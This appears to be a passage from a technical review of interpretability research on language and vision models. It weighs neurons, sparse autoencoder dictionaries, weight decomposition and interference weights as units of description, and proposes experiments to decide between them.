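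In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that he and others misread the early evidence for superposition. Their best-known example was an InceptionV1 circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later neurons to recover. When he re-examined the circuit, he found that no later neuron reads that combination. He attributes the confusing neurons in the last layers mostly to the architecture. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but in a version with the same size and training data and newer architectural improvements, 99 to 100% were easy to interpret.

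He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but these versions did not mix unrelated features the most. They should have if a shortage of neurons forced networks to mix such features.

For language models, Cammarata's evidence is less complete. In most current models, a neuron's value can be positive or negative, and he treats each sign, or *pole*, separately. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He thinks many apparent mixtures are one job that grew during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

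The 90% figure comes from what he calls preliminary audits, and he says it depends on which weak activations are included and what counts as a single job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a strict judge could count as separate jobs. The tools can also make related activations look unrelated. Some of the Titanic neuron's seemingly unrelated activations predicted that the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it used only earlier text.

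Whether a neuron has a single function also depends on whether one looks at its inputs or its output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel and in one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream. They also found that a neuron's output would mean roughly the same thing in most other layers, so the same label would work there.

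A stricter test is whether a label predicts what a neuron does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A model that read only a neuron's description could distinguish passages where the neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the model used the description to guess the neuron's value at each token. Substituting these guesses for the real values repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, where 100% is the most that such a substitution could repair. This result covers only strong activations, where the descriptions work best.

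There is also evidence against neurons, though from a much older network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that the components were more complete and easier to interpret. Cammarata's explanation for InceptionV1 might extend to AlexNet, but that would need to be tested separately.

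### Is a list of neurons short?

A description made of readable neurons can still be too long to read. For each token, the model selected parts of each layer containing 4,096 neurons. Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 strongest of these neurons and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. By the loss-to-compute conversion used earlier for SAEs, that increase is like training the model with about 56% of its original compute.

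Using the same bit count as for the GPT-2 SAE, naming 320 of 4,096 neurons takes about 1,600 bits and recording their values takes another 2,560. The total is about 4,200 bits per layer for each token, compared with 586 for the SAE's code. The models are too different for a fair comparison, and the neuron code needs no separate dictionary because its directions are already in the model's weights. But 320 labels per layer for every token are too many for a person to read.

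The number of neurons needed also grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a response to Goodfire, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token, across all layers, rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of ordinary (dense) models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.

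Tigges's model is a *mixture of experts*, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. inneratom-ai points out that Tigges's team left one MLP, which processes every token, out of their count. With that MLP included, the team's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together requires keeping only 12%.

For one narrow behaviour, however, a list of neurons can be quite short. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parents are". They scored each neuron by its estimated effect on the choice, kept the top $k$, and fixed all the others at their average values. Their measure of success was

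$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{nothing})},$$

where $m$ is the difference between the scores for the right and wrong verb forms, and "nothing" means that every neuron has its average value. If the difference is 4 for the full model, 0 with nothing and 3.8 with the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score, and fixing just those 200 removed nearly all of the model's preference. Circuits built from SAE latents needed about as many units.

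Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because neurons were defined as the coordinates of an MLP's output, which has no privileged basis. Using the hidden units instead, where the nonlinear function acts, made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

Arora and colleagues needed only 200 neurons to preserve one contrast between two words, with everything else held at its average, whereas inneratom-ai needed 286,000 to preserve the model's predictions for ordinary text. A neuron-based description can therefore be exact, or short for a chosen behaviour, but so far it hasn't been short for everything a model is doing at one token.

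These results may also depend on the text used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks whether neuron descriptions would still predict behaviour on jailbreaks, gibberish, or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Safety researchers care most about behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so good results on ordinary text may not be enough for them.

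### Will a large enough dictionary converge?

If networks represent a definite set of features, different SAEs should find the same ones as their dictionaries grow. Two studies from 2025 found evidence against this. In one, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. When the SAEs had 131,000 latents each, only about 30% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other.

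Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes. Some latents in the larger SAEs contained information the smaller ones lacked, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. They then trained another SAE on the dictionary directions to see whether these were combinations of simpler parts. A latent for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

An overlap of 30% does not necessarily mean that the features are arbitrary. If a network has a fixed list of features and each SAE finds a random 30% of them, two SAEs would share 30% of their latents, and larger dictionaries could still converge on the full list. The Einstein result is harder to explain this way, because the larger dictionary had learned a combination of things that a smaller one could already express.

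Even unlimited training data may not favour one dictionary over another. Suppose the months are equally common and evenly spaced around a circle, and an SAE has four latents for them. It could point these at January, April, July and October, or at February, May, August and November. Both options give the same error by symmetry, so the choice depends on the starting weights. A dictionary with a two-dimensional group for the whole circle would avoid this choice. The subspaces that grouped dictionaries find might therefore be more stable than single directions, although the axes within each group would remain arbitrary.

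Other evidence suggests that increasing dictionary size alone is unlikely to produce convergence. In synthetic data, SAEs can explain most of the variance while missing most of the true features, and training with too low an L0 can push even a correct dictionary towards a wrong one. In real models, some reconstruction error seems to remain however large the dictionary gets. A better training objective might overcome some of these problems, but squared error and sparsity do not seem to be enough.

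### Animals built from attributes

Even a perfect dictionary-learning method could fail if different parts of a network read the same activation in different coordinates. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at Goodfire, illustrates this with a model that represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace. The 50 dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness, and each animal's direction is a mixture of them. Circuits that look up facts about elephants read the elephant direction, while a circuit that connects furry animals with allergies uses only the furriness attribute.

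The problem arises even with two attributes. Let size be (1, 0), furriness (0, 1) and "elephant" (0.8, −0.6), meaning large and not furry. When the text mentions an elephant, the activation is (0.8, −0.6), which we can write as 1 unit of "elephant" or as 0.8 of size and −0.6 of furriness. A circuit for elephant facts reads the value 1, while a circuit that compares sizes reads 0.8.

Suppose we put all three directions into one dictionary. The sparsest code uses only "elephant" and sets size and furriness to zero, so a reader would conclude that the model isn't representing the elephant's size. Adding the two complete descriptions together gives (1.6, −1.2), which is twice the activation. Halving every coefficient gives the correct sum, with 0.5 for "elephant", 0.4 for size and −0.3 for furriness, but then none of the coefficients equals what the circuits read.

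At full scale, a circuit diagram based on these halved coefficients would be hard to follow. The circuit for elephant facts would get half its input from "elephant" and half from 50 attributes. Using only the attributes would keep the allergy circuit simple but give every animal fact 50 connections, and using only the animals would do the reverse. Each feature is one-dimensional, and a linear readout can recover it. The difficulty comes only from requiring the features to add up to the activation.

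Some researchers who discussed the example objected that a model like this has no separate concept of an elephant, only a set of attributes that often occur together, and that a good dictionary should list only the attributes. Bushnaq replied that the elephant direction is still special because the model has circuits that read exactly that combination of attributes, and a description in attributes alone would hide those circuits. On this view, breaking "Einstein" into simpler latents doesn't show that the Einstein latent was a mistake, since the model might use both it and the simpler latents.

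No one knows how often real models work like this. Bushnaq expects it to be common, since different circuits do not need to share coordinates, but he calls this a guess.

### Coordinates chosen by their effect on later layers

If activations can't settle the coordinates, the computation might. In 2024, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and their collaborators tried this with the *local interaction basis*. They first applied PCA and dropped any direction with no variance. They then rotated the axes according to how the next layer responds to small changes. If $J(x)$ is the matrix of these responses for input $x$, the new axes are the eigenvectors of

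$$M = \mathbb{E}\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big],$$

ordered by how strongly the next layer reacts to each.

In the earlier example with position and negation, suppose the next layer doubles negation and ignores position. Then $J = (0, 2)$ for every input, and $M$ has the value 0 for position and 4 for negation. The method drops position even though it accounts for 99% of the variance, whereas PCA would keep position and drop negation.

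The team hoped that in these coordinates each direction would affect only a few directions in the next layer. This worked in two small networks, one trained on modular addition and one on images. For modular addition, the directions formed clusters that matched the frequencies the network uses for its arithmetic. But in a small language model trained on children's stories, the connections were only slightly sparser than with PCA, and in GPT-2 small they were no sparser. The team found no modules or interpretable features in either language model.

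They had deliberately left out superposition to start with the simplest theory. A basis can't have more directions than dimensions, so no choice of axes could give each of 1,000 animals its own direction in a 50-dimensional subspace. The negative result therefore counts against using a single basis for language models, but not against using the computation to choose coordinates.

### Decomposing the weights

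Bushnaq's example suggests starting from the circuits and asking which directions each one reads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, do this by dividing up the network's weights instead of its activations. They call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta .$$

Each *subcomponent* $u_c v_c^\top$ reads the activation along one direction, $v_c$, and writes the result along another, $u_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns. The last term, $\Delta$, is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents leave out, so the sum is always exact.

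One subcomponent can read "elephant" and another can read size without conflict, because each circuit has its own weights. The subcomponents still have to sum to the network's weights, but the directions that circuits read no longer have to sum to the activation.

This alone would allow countless decompositions, so the method also requires that few subcomponents be necessary for any one token. A second network, trained alongside, gives each subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 (dispensable) and 1 (essential), and the loss penalizes the total importance. To check these values, the researchers run the model with altered weights

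$$W' = \sum_c m_c u_c v_c^\top + m_\Delta \Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1, \quad 0 \le m_\Delta \le 1,$$

and penalize any change in its output. An essential subcomponent has to stay at full strength. A dispensable one can have any strength from 0 to 1, and so can $\Delta$.

An earlier version of the method chose these strengths at random, whereas VPD searches for the ones that change the output most. Suppose two subcomponents have large, opposite effects that cancel out. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a decomposition that labels both as dispensable would pass a test that removes all dispensable subcomponents at once. Removing only one changes the output, and an adversarial search will find that case. If the decomposition passes the adversarial test, its short list of essential subcomponents doesn't rely on cancellations among the rest.

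The same requirement should discourage feature splitting. If the method divided a circuit that reads size into one subcomponent for elephants and another for mice, both would still respond to size whenever it was present, so the elephant subcomponent would still be needed on tokens about mice, and vice versa.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Under standard training objectives, VPD achieved a better balance between sparsity and preserving the model's behaviour than transcoders did. Its subcomponents were about as interpretable as transcoder latents, with less splitting. Unlike transcoders, it also worked on attention modules, where it found computations spread over several heads. The researchers also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons.

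This is the most direct attempt so far to make a description both readable and faithful to the computation, but only in a model about half the size of GPT-2 small. It describes which weights matter for an input but does not provide a short code for the activation, so storing or rebuilding activations would still require another method.

The results may also support the neuron view. Linda Linsefors, who also worked on VPD, notes that it found fewer active subcomponents in the MLPs than there are neurons. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) gives this as one reason to think that trained transformers use superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. Linsefors also argues that the residual stream needs compression more, and that using superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, neurons could be suitable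 coordinates for an MLP's hidden layer, while the residual stream needs a dictionary.

### Readable features with unreadable weights between them

Even with the right dictionary for the residual stream, the connections between its features could be misleading. If one unit writes along a direction $w$ and a later unit reads along $r$, the *virtual weight* between them is $r \cdot w$. In the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees, a unit that writes the first feature has a virtual weight of −½ to a unit that reads the second. This weight only reflects how the network fitted three features into two dimensions, but it makes the first feature appear to suppress the second.

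Anthropic's interpretability researchers call such connections *interference weights* if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains that the researchers traced circuits on one prompt at a time mainly to avoid these weights. The graph for a single prompt includes only the features active on that prompt. A general account of the model would have to include every connection, and many would be meaningless.

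In August 2026, Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* identified specific cases in a trained one-layer model with a 256-dimensional residual stream. The researchers replaced the model's MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features (plus an error term) and calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

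Given "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight from the last token, "IN", is to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The prediction is still correct because other contributions outweigh this incorrect one.

To find such weights systematically, the researchers measured each weight's *helpfulness*, the average rise in loss when they removed it, and its *effectiveness*, an estimate of how much it changes the predicted probabilities:

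$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

Here $a$ lists the weight's contributions to the output scores, and the variance counts each token in proportion to its predicted probability $p$. A weight that adds 1 to the score of a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of about 0.1 on that input. If the token's probability is 0.0001, the effectiveness is only 0.00005. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is large, but its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the best weights from the same token.

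A weight's size was a poor guide to its usefulness, since helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. For one feature that is active on line breaks, the largest incoming weights came from positions in the text. A second path through attention almost cancels these weights, so they could misleadingly suggest that the feature depends on position.

Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million, or 17 times the number of parameters in the model. The researchers also count more helpful weights than original parameters, but they suspect that better coordinates would reduce the number of weights further.

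So even in a one-layer model, features that people can label don't by themselves make the computation readable. This is a problem for using either neurons or SAE latents as general-purpose coordinates, because both kinds of unit have to interact through the residual stream.

### Several descriptions and an explicit remainder

One can keep a readable part and state exactly what is left, instead of looking for one complete set of readable coordinates. The error nodes in circuit tracing and the $\Delta$ in VPD already record what is left in this way. The J-space component holds less than a tenth of an activation's variance and is useful only if one remembers how large the remainder is.

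A remainder can also have structure. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that part of an SAE's error represents how features combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". Claflin trained an SAE on OpenLLaMA-3B together with a second component that adds a correction computed from linear terms and pairwise products of the SAE's latents. Reconstruction error was 41% lower than with an ordinary SAE, and KL divergence in the splice test was about 52% lower.

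Nearly all of this came from the linear terms, which alone reduced the KL divergence by 51%, compared with 9% for the products. A linear correction from a latent gives that latent a second output direction, so it need not involve combinations of features. The experiment therefore shows that one can recover more of the remainder, but it is only weak evidence that the remainder mostly encodes how features combine.

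This approach also involves choosing coordinates for each task. For example, twenty directions were enough to predict brain recordings but would be poor for reconstruction. Neurons also suit some tasks better than others. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

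Even for steering, a direction may not have a single meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on its strength. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but towards an unrelated third task when added together. He optimized these vectors to behave this way, so they may be unlike anything that occurs in normal use. But they show that the rest of the network can respond to a direction very nonlinearly, so a label that is accurate at one strength may be wrong at another.

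Accepting several descriptions risks letting almost any description count as useful for something. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the field to brain imaging in 2009, when a standard analysis found signs of social judgement in the scan of a dead salmon. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. They also stress *identifiability*, whether the data could single out one explanation. Reconstruction data could not do this for the two sets of months.

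### Experiments that could decide between them

If neurons are the right units, their descriptions should continue to predict the model's behaviour on unfamiliar text, and the number of neurons needed for a given behaviour should stay small as models grow. Repeating the verb-agreement experiment with many behaviours across the Gemma 3 family would test the second prediction. If the circuits stayed at a few hundred neurons while the number active per token rose 20-fold, larger models would be doing more things at once. If the circuits also grew, neurons would be worse units of description in larger models.

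If the dictionary view is right, SAEs with different starting weights should agree more as their dictionaries grow and their training improves. The latents they share should also predict the effects of interventions better than the latents that only one SAE has, since SAEs could agree on the wrong features. If agreement stopped increasing while reconstruction continued to improve, the extra latents would probably reflect the training method more than the network.

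To test the idea that circuits use different coordinates, one could train a small network in which some outputs depend on an animal's identity and others on its attributes, then check that the network builds its representation of each animal from the attributes. An SAE should find the identity coordinates, the attribute coordinates, or a confusing mixture of the two, while VPD should find weights that read each set.

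In a language model, one could change an attribute slightly and see which answers change. Adding 0.2 of furriness to the elephant in the two-dimensional example raises the furriness reading from −0.6 to −0.4, but lowers the elephant reading only from 1 to 0.88, so answers about allergies should change more than answers about elephants. A change along the elephant direction should affect both, by amounts that one can calculate in advance. If the answers did not match these predictions, the model would probably be storing animals and attributes separately, and a single dictionary could list them all.

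The case for using several descriptions would be weakest if one method did best on every task. Researchers could test this by comparing neurons, SAE latents and VPD subcomponents from the same model on detection, steering and circuit tracing, with the same number of bits for each and text not used to fit any of them. The test should include a network with random weights as a control, since SAEs can find plausible latents even in such a network. If the ranking varied by task, and did so in the same way in other models, researchers would have good reason to keep choosing coordinates to suit the task.
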